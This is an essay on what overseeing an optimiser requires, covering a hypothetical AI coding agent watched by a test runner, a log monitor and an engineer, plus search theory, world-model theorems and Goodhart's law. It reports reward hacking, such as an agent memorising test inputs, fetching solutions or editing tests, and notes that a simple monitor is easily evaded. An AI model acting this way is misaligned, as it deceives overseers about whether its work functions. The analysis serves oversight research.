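# What overseeing an optimiser requires, and whether the supervisor must be intelligent or a person

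## Optimisers, measured objectives and supervisors

An optimiser is any process that searches among possibilities and favours those that score higher on some quantity. Natural selection is one, since variants that leave more offspring become more common. So is the algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its errors shrink, and so is a program that tries thousands of delivery routes and keeps the quickest. Optimisers are useful because they find things nobody planned, but this is also why people set up supervisors to watch them and stop them if necessary. Steam engines had governors and companies had boards long before computers existed. Optimisers now include AI agents that work unattended for hours and produce more than any person can read, and people disagree about what can oversee them. Some hold that the supervisor has to understand what it watches, match it in intelligence, or be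 a human being.

*Defining optimization*, an entry in a research wiki, acknowledges that researchers have no agreed formal definition of optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes a strict one, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective function, a scoring rule that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search. The optimiser was the person who looked through possible designs for one that worked. The essay *The ground of optimization* uses a broader definition, which includes any physical system that moves from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of end states and keeps doing so when something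 disturbs it. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a building site with its crew, because the crew will rebuild a wall if someone pulls it down.

Search is the part of optimisation that matters for oversight, because a searching process may find an option its designers never considered. A ball in a valley can only roll down, so it does not count as an optimiser here. Natural selection does count, although nothing in nature writes down a fitness score. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example of an optimiser, but they warn readers not to take the analogy too far.

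### A program that writes software

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write software. An engineer describes what she wants in ordinary language and supplies a suite of tests, which are short programs that each run a piece of the new code and check the result. The agent writes a version, runs the tests, and revises the code until as many tests as possible pass. The agent is the optimiser. The number of tests passed is the measured objective, meaning the quantity that something computes and the optimiser increases. The intended aim is software that works for the people who use it, which is what the engineer wanted that number to represent.

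An agent can score well on a measured objective and still fall far short of the intended aim. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel, and wrote two sets of tests for each. The agents could see and run the first set, which tested each feature alone. The second set was hidden and combined the same features, as real use would: for a database, a single query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters it. The written specification required these combinations, so a sound program should pass both sets. Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower, by 43 to 48 percentage points in the runs that used the coding agent Claude Code. For a task that called for a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine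 can run, one agent delivered 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, the usual term for raising the measured objective in a way that defeats the intended aim. Some of the gap is probably inability, since weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they tried to make the features work together and failed. But reward hacking in this sense requires no intention to cheat, and an engineer who looks only at the visible score can't tell cheating from inability. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that this sometimes happens with tests taken from open-source projects, which were written to validate one particular change and may fail a good solution with a different design.

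A supervisor is whatever observes an optimiser, judges what it does and can change or stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process, a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Three supervisors watch the software agent.

One supervisor is the test runner, a script that runs the tests and blocks any version of the code that fails. It carries out the whole supervision loop in a very simple form. Its weakness is that it checks the same score the agent is trying to raise, so it lets bad code through wherever the score differs from the aim.

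A second program can also monitor how the agent works. This is useful because, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains, tests show only whether a change to the code passes, not how the agent arrived at it. The agent may have fetched the original human solution from the internet or edited the tests. The second program reads the log of the agent's commands and halts the run when it finds such a step.

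The engineer reads the code and accepts or refuses it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives some idea of what her reading adds. (SWE-bench is a collection of real problems from open-source projects. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.) METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. Some of the refused code was merely untidy, but some broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Newer agents may well do better. The maintainers were also inconsistent with their projects' earlier decisions, accepting only 68% of the human-written changes that those projects had already accepted. The estimate of one half is adjusted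 for this inconsistency.

Some definitions of oversight would exclude the test runner and the second program. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they need to. That suits the paper's purpose, which is partly to help organisations meet laws that require human oversight. But as a general definition of oversight, it would simply assume that a supervisor has to be a person. The broader definition leaves open both whether a supervisor has to be a person and whether it is effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effectiveness: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

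### Before, during and after

Much of the engineer's influence comes before the agent starts. She chooses the tests, keeps some of them hidden, and can cut off the agent's internet access so that it can't look up a solution to copy. While the agent works, the second program monitors it and can stop it. Afterwards the engineer inspects the result and repairs it or sends it back.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the corresponding kinds of human oversight anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous. They also distinguish a "gate" from a "switch", a difference that timing alone doesn't show. The engineer is a gate if no code reaches customers until she signs, and a switch if the code goes out by default and she has an hour to call it back. The two arrangements look much the same on an ordinary day, but when she is ill, no code goes out if she is a gate, while all of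 it does if she is a switch.

A review after the agent has finished can still prevent the harm if it happens before anyone uses the code. Baum and Laux reserve "asynchronous" for reviews that come too late for the output in question and can only change what the system does next. In medicine, Gaube and colleagues contrast a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient with a system designer who notices performance drifting over many cases and retrains the system.

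A supervisor often can't choose freely among these times. Emergency braking in a self-driving car happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but people can adjust the thresholds that trigger it, which Baum and Laux count as anticipatory oversight. Acting early takes foresight, because the engineer has to guess which shortcuts the search might find. If she inspects the finished program instead, she doesn't have to guess, but she does have to recognise the shortcut, and by then some harms can't be undone.

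### Measuring, understanding and general intelligence

People arguing about supervisors tend to confuse three abilities. Measuring is reading the value of a quantity, which the test runner does well. Understanding is having a model of what a quantity or an action means and what it leads to. For example, an engineer who finds that the agent has deleted a test can predict that some customer will run into the fault the test was meant to catch. General intelligence is competence across a wide and open-ended range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

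Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. A chess engine has an excellent model of what follows from each move, and in that sense it understands chess positions, but it can do nothing else. An engineer without access to the logs is still intelligent, but she cannot measure anything.

The second program might be a ten-line filter that halts the run whenever a command touches the folder of tests, or a language model that reads the commands and predicts what they will lead to. The filter detects an event but has no model of why the event matters. Predicting what commands will lead to takes at least some understanding, even if one thinks language models have little. The filter is predictable and takes little compute, but it is easy to get around, because an agent that copies its answers from the internet never touches the folder.

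### Three senses of "person"

The word "person" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean a responsible agent, whom others can hold to account and ask for reasons. It may also be meant in the legal sense, where a natural person is a human being and a legal person is anything the law treats as having rights or duties, including companies. Or it may mean a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. Most adults are all of these, so in everyday life people don't need to say which they mean.

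The word "person" has several meanings, and an infant fits only some of them. As Kurki (2023) explains in *Legal Personhood*, an infant is a natural person in law from birth, but other people have to exercise its rights for it and nobody holds it responsible for what it does. Its welfare still matters. A company is nearly the opposite, since it has debts and contracts but no welfare of its own. The legal scholar Eric Orts, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026), cites the philosopher John Dewey's 1926 proposal to treat "person" in law as a synonym for a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". Just as "dry" means something different for wine than for solids, the legal meaning of "person" would then not depend on what the word means in psychology or morals.

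There is less agreement outside the law about what makes something a person. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), almost everyone accepts that a being is a person if it is both sentient and able to act on moral reasons, but philosophers dispute whether either property is enough on its own. The ability to act on moral reasons matters more for oversight, because a supervisor should be able to answer for its decisions. It is much less obvious why a supervisor should also be able to suffer, so anyone who would require this needs to argue for it.

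### The fuse, the thermostat, the auditor and the board

A fuse is a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current flows through it, which breaks the circuit. When fitted to a motor whose controller keeps searching for more output, a fuse supervises an optimiser, though nobody would call it intelligent or a person. It produces no reading, and its melting serves as detection, decision and intervention at once.

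A thermostat measures the temperature at its sensor, compares it with a set value and turns the heating on or off. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the house goes cold, because the thermostat cannot distinguish a warm sensor from a warm house. The test runner fails in the same way when an agent memorises the tests.

An outside auditor understands accounts, can learn an unfamiliar business, and is a person in all three senses. She has every property that people propose as a requirement for supervisors. But she cannot rewrite a company's books or dismiss its managers. She gives or withholds an opinion, and because she cannot stop things herself, as the fuse can, someone else has to act.

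A company board has that power, since it can usually dismiss the chief executive. It can plausibly bear responsibility too. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) cites the philosopher Virginia Held for the view that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, whereas a random collection of individuals cannot. A board has such a procedure, with votes and minutes. But it is not a human being, and it has no welfare apart from that of its members. Even its understanding is spread across its members, as the director who follows the accounts may not be the one who follows the engineering. Chin and colleagues accordingly count companies as setting goals without requiring consciousness, and do the same for AI systems that behave in a sufficiently goal-directed way.

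One objection to that last step is that a board gets its intelligence, and perhaps its accountability, from its human members. Boards are therefore good evidence that a supervisor need not be a single human being, but very weak evidence that oversight can do without human beings.

### Three claims

With the terms separated, the disagreement about supervisors comes down to three claims.

1. *An optimiser must understand its objective.* If this were true, anything that pushed a quantity up effectively would need some grasp of what the quantity meant, and a supervisor could worry less about mindless processes. Natural selection looks like an immediate counterexample, though it is a fair question whether an agent that plans ahead could manage equally blindly.

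2. *A supervisor must be intelligent.* In its strong form, the supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that any supervisor adequate to audit a general AI is itself a general AI, which then needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. "General" there refers to a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself open-endedly, which is a different thing from being good at many tasks.

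3. *A supervisor must be a person.* European law already contains a version of this. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that natural persons be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, from December 2027 at the earliest. "Natural person" is a legal category, while the moral case for a human supervisor mostly appeals to responsibility, and a good argument for a responsible supervisor may or may not be an argument for a human one.

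## How a measured objective is optimised without being understood

Some optimisers have no model of what they are optimising. They repeatedly change something, measure the result, and keep the change if the score is no worse. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) describes one of the simplest versions, called randomised local search. The program starts with a random string of ones and zeros. At each step, it flips one digit at random and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one.

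### Finding a hundred ones

Take a string of 100 bits whose score is the number of ones in it, and suppose that 50 bits are wrong at the start, meaning that they are zeros. A random flip hits a zero half the time, so the first improvement takes two tries on average. After that the zeros become scarcer and harder to hit. With k zeros left, the chance of hitting one is k/100 and the average wait is 100/k tries, so the last zero alone takes 100. The waits add up to

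100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/2 + 100/1 ≈ 450 tries.

The last five zeros take about as long as the first 45. For a completely random start, where the number of zeros varies around 50, the formula in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) gives almost the same average, about 449.

Blind sampling, by contrast, draws whole strings at random until one happens to be all ones. There are 2^100 possible strings, or about 10^30, so a computer that tested a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years on average. Local search at the same speed would finish in under a millionth of a second, and it is faster only because it keeps partial successes.

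The search program uses only whether the new string scored at least as well as the old one. Nothing in it refers to ones, so if the score instead counted matches with a secret 100-bit string, the same code would find the secret just as quickly. Doerr and Doerr's result holds for every monotonic score, meaning any score that rises whenever a zero becomes a one, even if some bits count a million times more than others.

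Understanding would still save time here. Each bit contributes to the score independently, so a program that used this fact could flip each bit once, in order, and finish within 100 tries. Someone who knew that the score counted ones would just write down a hundred ones. Understanding therefore saves at most a few hundred tests in this problem, which is trivial for a computer but would matter a great deal if every test meant building a bridge.

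### Selection, training and AlphaEvolve

In natural selection, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes produce variants, survival and reproduction measure them, and inheritance keeps the successful ones. The process is much messier than local search because a good variant can die out by bad luck, and what counts as good changes with the climate and the surrounding organisms. But partial successes matter in the same way. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal detect a shadow, and a patch in a hollow also lets it detect roughly where the light comes from, so each step towards an eye can spread before the next one appears. If only a complete eye were useful, a lineage would have to find it by chance among an astronomical number of variants.

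Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, calculates which changes to make instead of guessing. A known formula links the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, to its error on the training examples, so calculus can show whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. The algorithm moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, then calculates again. Finding these effects by trial would take a separate test for each parameter, perhaps billions per step, whereas the standard calculation finds them all with a few times the computation of a single test. Gradient descent usually doesn't check whether a step helped, because a small enough step in the calculated direction nearly always does. It uses much richer information than local search, but that information is still about a single number, the error. The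 same arithmetic will train a network to find tumours or to predict which advertisement someone will click.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better computer programs, is a harder case because language models write the variations. According to Google Cloud's user guide *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve proposes candidate programs and receives a score for each. The user writes the evaluator, the code that calculates the scores, and chooses where to run it. Someone who wants faster software might use negative running time as the score, so that faster programs score higher. AlphaEvolve cannot work on problems that need a person to judge candidates during the search.

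The guide suggests a workaround for matters of taste. An expert picks the better output in each of a set of pairs, and the user fits a statistical model to those choices. The model then scores outputs without further input from the expert.

The language model that edits code in AlphaEvolve draws on a lot of knowledge about programming, which is presumably why its edits are so much better than random ones. But knowing how to make a program faster is different from knowing why anyone wants it faster. The guide tells users to decide what the number represents before they write any evaluator code, and no step in the loop requires AlphaEvolve to have that information.

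### A circuit that nobody understood

In the examples so far, somebody could explain why the winning solution works. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson reported one that he could not fully explain. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a chip whose internal connections can be rewritten by software. An engineer with a clock signal or a few outside components would find this task easy, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought it couldn't be done. The difficulty is that each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, while the waves to be told apart are about 100,000 times slower.

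A string of 1,800 bits set the configuration of those 100 cells. Thompson began with 50 random strings and loaded each onto the real chip. The chip then received ten half-second tones, five of each pitch in random order, and the string's score was roughly the difference between the average output voltages for the two pitches. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 from parents it chose by rank, combining some pairs and flipping an average of 2.7 random bits in each new string.

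None of the initial strings could do the task. The best one gave a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", and by about generation 4,100 its behaviour looked perfect. The run lasted two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. It used about 250,000 tests in a space of roughly 10^542 configurations.

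When Thompson analysed the circuit, he found that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a fixed value. He suspected that they acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. Later probing detected no activity in the circuit while a pulse was arriving, but within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, the output depended on how long the pulse had been. The investigators could explain most of what happens next, but they never identified the physical effect behind the timing.

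Digital designers avoid such effects by restricting how components may interact, so that a person can reason about the whole circuit. The search had no such restriction, and it did not select for circuits that would work in other conditions. The circuit was reliable over the 10-degree range of temperatures during the run, but faltered when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score when it was moved to another region of the same chip. A hundred more generations there restored perfect performance, again without anyone having to work out what had gone wrong.

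Thompson understood the objective, including what the tones were for and why the voltages should differ, but not the solution. An engineer who receives thousands of lines of working code from an agent may be in a similar position.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this general pattern "competence without comprehension" and develops the idea at length in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. He credits Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with overturning the common assumption that skill comes from understanding, which is why we send children to school to understand things before they do them. Darwin showed how a process without any insight could produce a bird's wing, and Turing showed how a machine could do perfect arithmetic by following simple rules, without knowing what arithmetic is.

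Dennett also argues that there can be a reason for something without anyone having that reason in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick will then get all the food, but neither the chick nor anything else in the history of cuckoos has known this. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. Because of them, what an optimiser produces looks as if somebody had thought it through, which makes it tempting to credit the optimiser with understanding.

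In the engineered cases, unlike natural selection, someone does seem to have understood the objective before the optimisation began. Thompson chose the tones and the scoring formula, and AlphaEvolve's users write its evaluators. But if only the people who wrote the score understand the intended aim, then nothing in the optimisation loop represents whatever they left out of the score.

Dennett's claim is also more modest than the slogan suggests, since he doesn't hold that comprehension is useless or an illusion. He thinks it comes in degrees and is built from many small competences, so there is no sharp line where it begins. That makes it awkward to say flatly that AlphaEvolve's language models understand nothing. For the argument here, it is enough that some very effective optimisers, such as local search, clearly lack understanding wherever one draws the line.

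### Flat landscapes and traps

Vary-measure-keep depends heavily on the score giving partial credit. Suppose that one particular 100-bit string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. A combination lock works the same way, since it stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all of them are. Researchers picture scores as heights in a landscape and call this problem a needle, because it has a single spike on a flat plain. As *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) points out, every new string on the plain scores the same as the last, so the program accepts every flip and wanders at random until it hits the spike. That takes about as long as blind sampling, which is again 40 trillion years.

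Thompson ran into a milder version of this problem in earlier experiments. His test registered only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold separating a digital 0 from a digital 1, and the search failed. It succeeded once the score responded to small differences in average voltage, so a circuit barely better than useless could still score higher than the others. AlphaEvolve's guide similarly warns that a score that moves inconsistently gives the search no direction.

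Following a rising score can also lead a search to a useless design. In Thompson's set-up, circuits that just wired the input to the output earned a small positive score because of slight quirks in how his equipment measured the two tones. Every small change lowered their score, so the search got stuck there. Thompson had to calibrate the formula until these circuits scored exactly zero. A search with a population and some randomness can escape shallow traps, but this one was too deep, and someone who knew what the score was for had to notice that the leading circuits were worthless.

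### Why structure matters

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 paper *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives a general reason why these methods depend so much on the problem. It proves that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible assignment of scores to a finite set of candidates, provided that all assignments have equal weight and repeat tests of the same candidate aren't counted. In symbols, the sum of P(d | f, m, a) over all f is the same for every search algorithm a, where f is an assignment of scores and d is the sequence of scores obtained from m different tests.

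The proof gives every assignment of scores to candidates equal weight, which amounts to rolling a separate die for each candidate's score. The rolls are independent, so the scores seen so far carry no information about the rest. Whatever rule an algorithm uses to pick its next candidate, that candidate's score is a fresh roll. Under these conditions, local search does no better than blind sampling or a method that always moves towards the worst score it can find.

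If the scores in the hundred-ones problem, including the single perfect 100, were shuffled randomly among the strings, strings that differ in one bit would have unrelated scores. Local search would then usually stall somewhere in the sixties, at a string that happens to score higher than its 100 neighbours. The original problem was easy because changing one bit changed the score by only one, so a good string was surrounded by other good strings.

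General-purpose optimisers can work despite the theorem, because real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible score assignments. Almost all of those assignments are patternless tables with 10^30 entries, which nobody could write down. In real problems, there are often patterns to exploit. For example, a slightly longer wing usually has slightly more lift. Such regularities are common enough in physics, and in many engineering problems, that a simple search can exploit them without representing them.

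The theorem also applies to a searcher with understanding. Even a brilliant engineer would do no better than chance on the shuffled problem, because it has no structure to understand. Insight into a problem's actual structure helps, and a blind method can benefit similarly if its way of making changes happens to fit that structure. A blind method can therefore sometimes succeed where understanding might have seemed necessary, though somebody may still have to arrange the fit, as Thompson did when he replaced the threshold with an average.

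### When an optimiser needs a model of the world

These searches can all test a candidate and discard it if it fails, but an agent often can't. A robot repairing a broken machine may have only one chance, and it must choose its first action before seeing the outcome. Such an agent seems to need a world model, an internal predictor of what each action leads to in each situation, though the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He held that agents could behave intelligently by reacting to what they sense. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes that the term "world model" is still loosely defined and covers everything from video generators to simulators.

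Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, made the question precise enough to prove a result. Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities stay fixed, the agent always sees which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. A world model is a set of estimates of P for every combination of state, action and next state. The agent's goal is a series of sub-goals to be achieved in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best achievable chance.

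Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent that keeps its failure rate at or below δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is more than 1. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate of every P, and the error of each estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a transition that happens half the time, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this comes to √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate would lie between 0.425 and 0.575.

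The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever starts a machine with probability P. The agent gets a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have at most k of 50 pulls succeed, or raise its right arm and then have more than k succeed. It must choose an arm before it pulls the lever. If P is one half, a competent agent will choose left when k is 35 and right when k is 15, and will switch near 25. The switching point divided by 50 is an estimate of P. An agent with a higher failure rate may switch in slightly the wrong place, which is why δ appears in the bound. Fifty pulls require a depth of 101, since the choice of arm is one sub-goal and each pull adds two. The resulting bound of 0.075 is close to the typical error from watching 50 pulls and counting the successes.

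Halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 still has an error bound of about 0.22 at depth 101, so even a poor long-range planner must have learned something about its world. But for a transition that happens only 1% of the time, the bound at δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat that event as impossible and stay within the bound, which is worrying if the event is an accident.

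The assumption about all goals is demanding, and the agents that Richens and colleagues trained did not meet it. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that the assumption cannot hold for goals of unlimited depth. If an agent chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, and is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some deep enough goal on which it does worse. They conclude that an agent's knowledge of the world is accurate only in parts. An agent that shops online has to be right about the login page but can be completely wrong about pages it never needs. Their method can certify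 individual parts of this knowledge, but it checks the agent's choices against the true probability, which somebody must already know.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 2 of the same work by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals must be met right after the first action. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices put no useful bound on any transition probability. For example, an agent that always pulls the better of two levers is optimal whether that lever works 90% of the time or 30%. It has to rank the levers correctly, but that requires much less information than a model of how often each one works.

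Natural selection and local search are short-sighted in much the same way. Both keep or reject a change according to its immediate effect on the score, and neither can accept a loss now for a gain ten steps later except by luck. What they produce, however, may not be short-sighted. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced animals that plan. Gradient descent has no world model, but it can train an agent that satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1 and therefore has one.

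Three papers from 2026 test how widely the result applies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot see the full state of the world. Randomness makes the estimates worse, raising the bound in the lever example from 0.075 to about 0.12. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could decide every bet by tossing a coin and reveal nothing.

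Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests, which is closer to how anyone would measure a real system. Nayebi also proves that if two situations look identical now but call for opposite, confident bets because of what happened earlier, an agent that does well must remember the difference. Both conclusions depend on the tests, because an agent doesn't have to represent a distinction that none of its goals depends on. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers the related case of an agent that isn't told which task or world it is facing and has only its own experience to go on. Whatever it knows about the world must then be in its memory.

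*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment when that policy is optimal for one fixed reward. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. This is because there are m^n possible policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, roughly the content of ten random letters, while a complete description of the same environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. The agent might know more than its policy shows, but it doesn't need to in order to be optimal for that reward.

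### Knowing what follows without knowing what it was for

The theorems are about what actions lead to, not what a quantity means, so they cover only part of understanding. Even on that part, Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that a world model is present in the agent's choices, but doesn't settle whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent can be said to know.

They also point out that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective. This makes it useful, but it also means that having one is little evidence that a system pursues the intended aim. With an excellent model of its situation, the software agent from the compiler task could correctly predict that a table of memorised inputs would pass the visible tests and that real programs would then fail to compile. Neither prediction gives the agent a reason to prefer a working compiler if its score depends only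 on the visible tests. Even a perfect world model doesn't rule out reward hacking, and may well make it easier.

If an agent deals with people, it seems that a sufficiently good model would include the engineer, and therefore what she wanted. Today's language models can often describe quite accurately what a user meant. But in such a model, her wishes are one more fact about the world. An agent could use that fact to give her what she wants, or to predict which shortcuts she won't notice.

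Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world if its goals concern only what it observes. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, it needs to know nothing about that world. His proof for agents with limited sight instead states goals in terms of what is really the case, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. A measured objective is usually a goal about observations, because a test count or a sensor reading is itself an observation. An agent that pursues one over many steps needs to predict the reading, and it needs to know about what lies behind the reading only as far as that helps it predict.

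## What a fixed score misses when optimisation is strong

A scoring rule with a pass mark, like the test runner from the software example, is about the simplest kind of supervisor. Counting passed tests works fairly well on code that people write in the ordinary way, because code that passes more tests is usually better. It works less well when an agent produces a thousand versions and keeps the one that passes the most tests.

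This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This saying is too general to show how much damage to expect, which depends on what kind of errors the measure makes.

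### The best of a thousand

Suppose each of 1,000 versions of a program has a true value, meaning how well it would serve its users, and a score equal to that true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The winning score therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

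On average, only half of that 4.6 is true value, about 2.3. The two components have the same distribution and the selection depends only on their sum, so by symmetry they contribute equally. If the engineer could have ranked the versions by true value, she would have got 3.24. Selecting by score still helped her a lot, since a version picked at random is worth 0 on average.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for bell curves. If V is the true value and E is the error, true value makes up Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) of a high score. If the error had half the spread of the true value, the share would be 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%.

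This kind of failure is easy to correct. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) describes it in business decisions and shows that Bayesian methods can remove the bias, in effect by discounting each estimate according to its noise. Here the engineer would halve every score. That corrects her expectations, but it can change which version ranks first only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a version that scores 3 on the original suite has an expected value of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 on a suite with half the error has an expected value of 2, so the second is the better choice.

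### When more selection makes things worse

With bell-curve errors, a longer search always helps a little. Gao and colleagues found that in practice a longer search can make results worse. They used a large scoring model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. They then picked answers by the small models' scores, in one experiment taking the best of up to 60,000. As selection became stricter, the large model's score for the chosen answers rose and then fell. The formula that fitted best was d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original ones and α and β are constants. This peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the gain is gone. The researchers point out that independent bell-curve noise could never produce a fall, so it cannot fully explain the small models' errors.

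One possibility is that the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose that one version in 1,000 triggers a glitch in the scoring script that adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to that version's score. The glitch is as likely to affect a bad program as a good one. The table gives the average true value of the winner.

| Versions tested | Bell-curve errors only | With rare glitches |
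|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

A glitch almost never appears among ten versions, but at least one appears among 1,000 versions 63% of the time, and a version with a glitch nearly always wins. Such a version is effectively a random program, so the effort of testing the others is wasted.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference between the two columns. On a bell curve, values quickly become rarer further from the mean. Of those at least 4 standard deviations above it, fewer than one in 100 reach 5. A very high total is therefore most likely to combine a fairly high value with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, it is most likely to come from one enormous error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's,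 then as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the candidates above it falls back to the average for all candidates.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For errors with heavier tails than a bell curve, the paper suggests, as a rough limit, keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Picking one version in 1,000 would need a correlation of about 0.9999995.

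It isn't clear how often errors are this bad. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models that score text, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring text gained little.

The bigger weakness of these theorems is that most assume the error is independent of the true value. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that people usually worry about a different problem, where a score tracks the goal in familiar conditions but not elsewhere. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this extremal Goodhart and distinguishes it from regressional Goodhart, which is selection for noise. For example, passing a test suite is good evidence that code works if its programmers wanted working software, but it may be no evidence if the code was written only to pass the suite.

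When error and goal are linked, the weight of the tail alone no longer determines whether strong optimisation harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case in which the goal is lowest where the score is highest, and lighter tails make the goal fall faster.

### Acting on the measuring process

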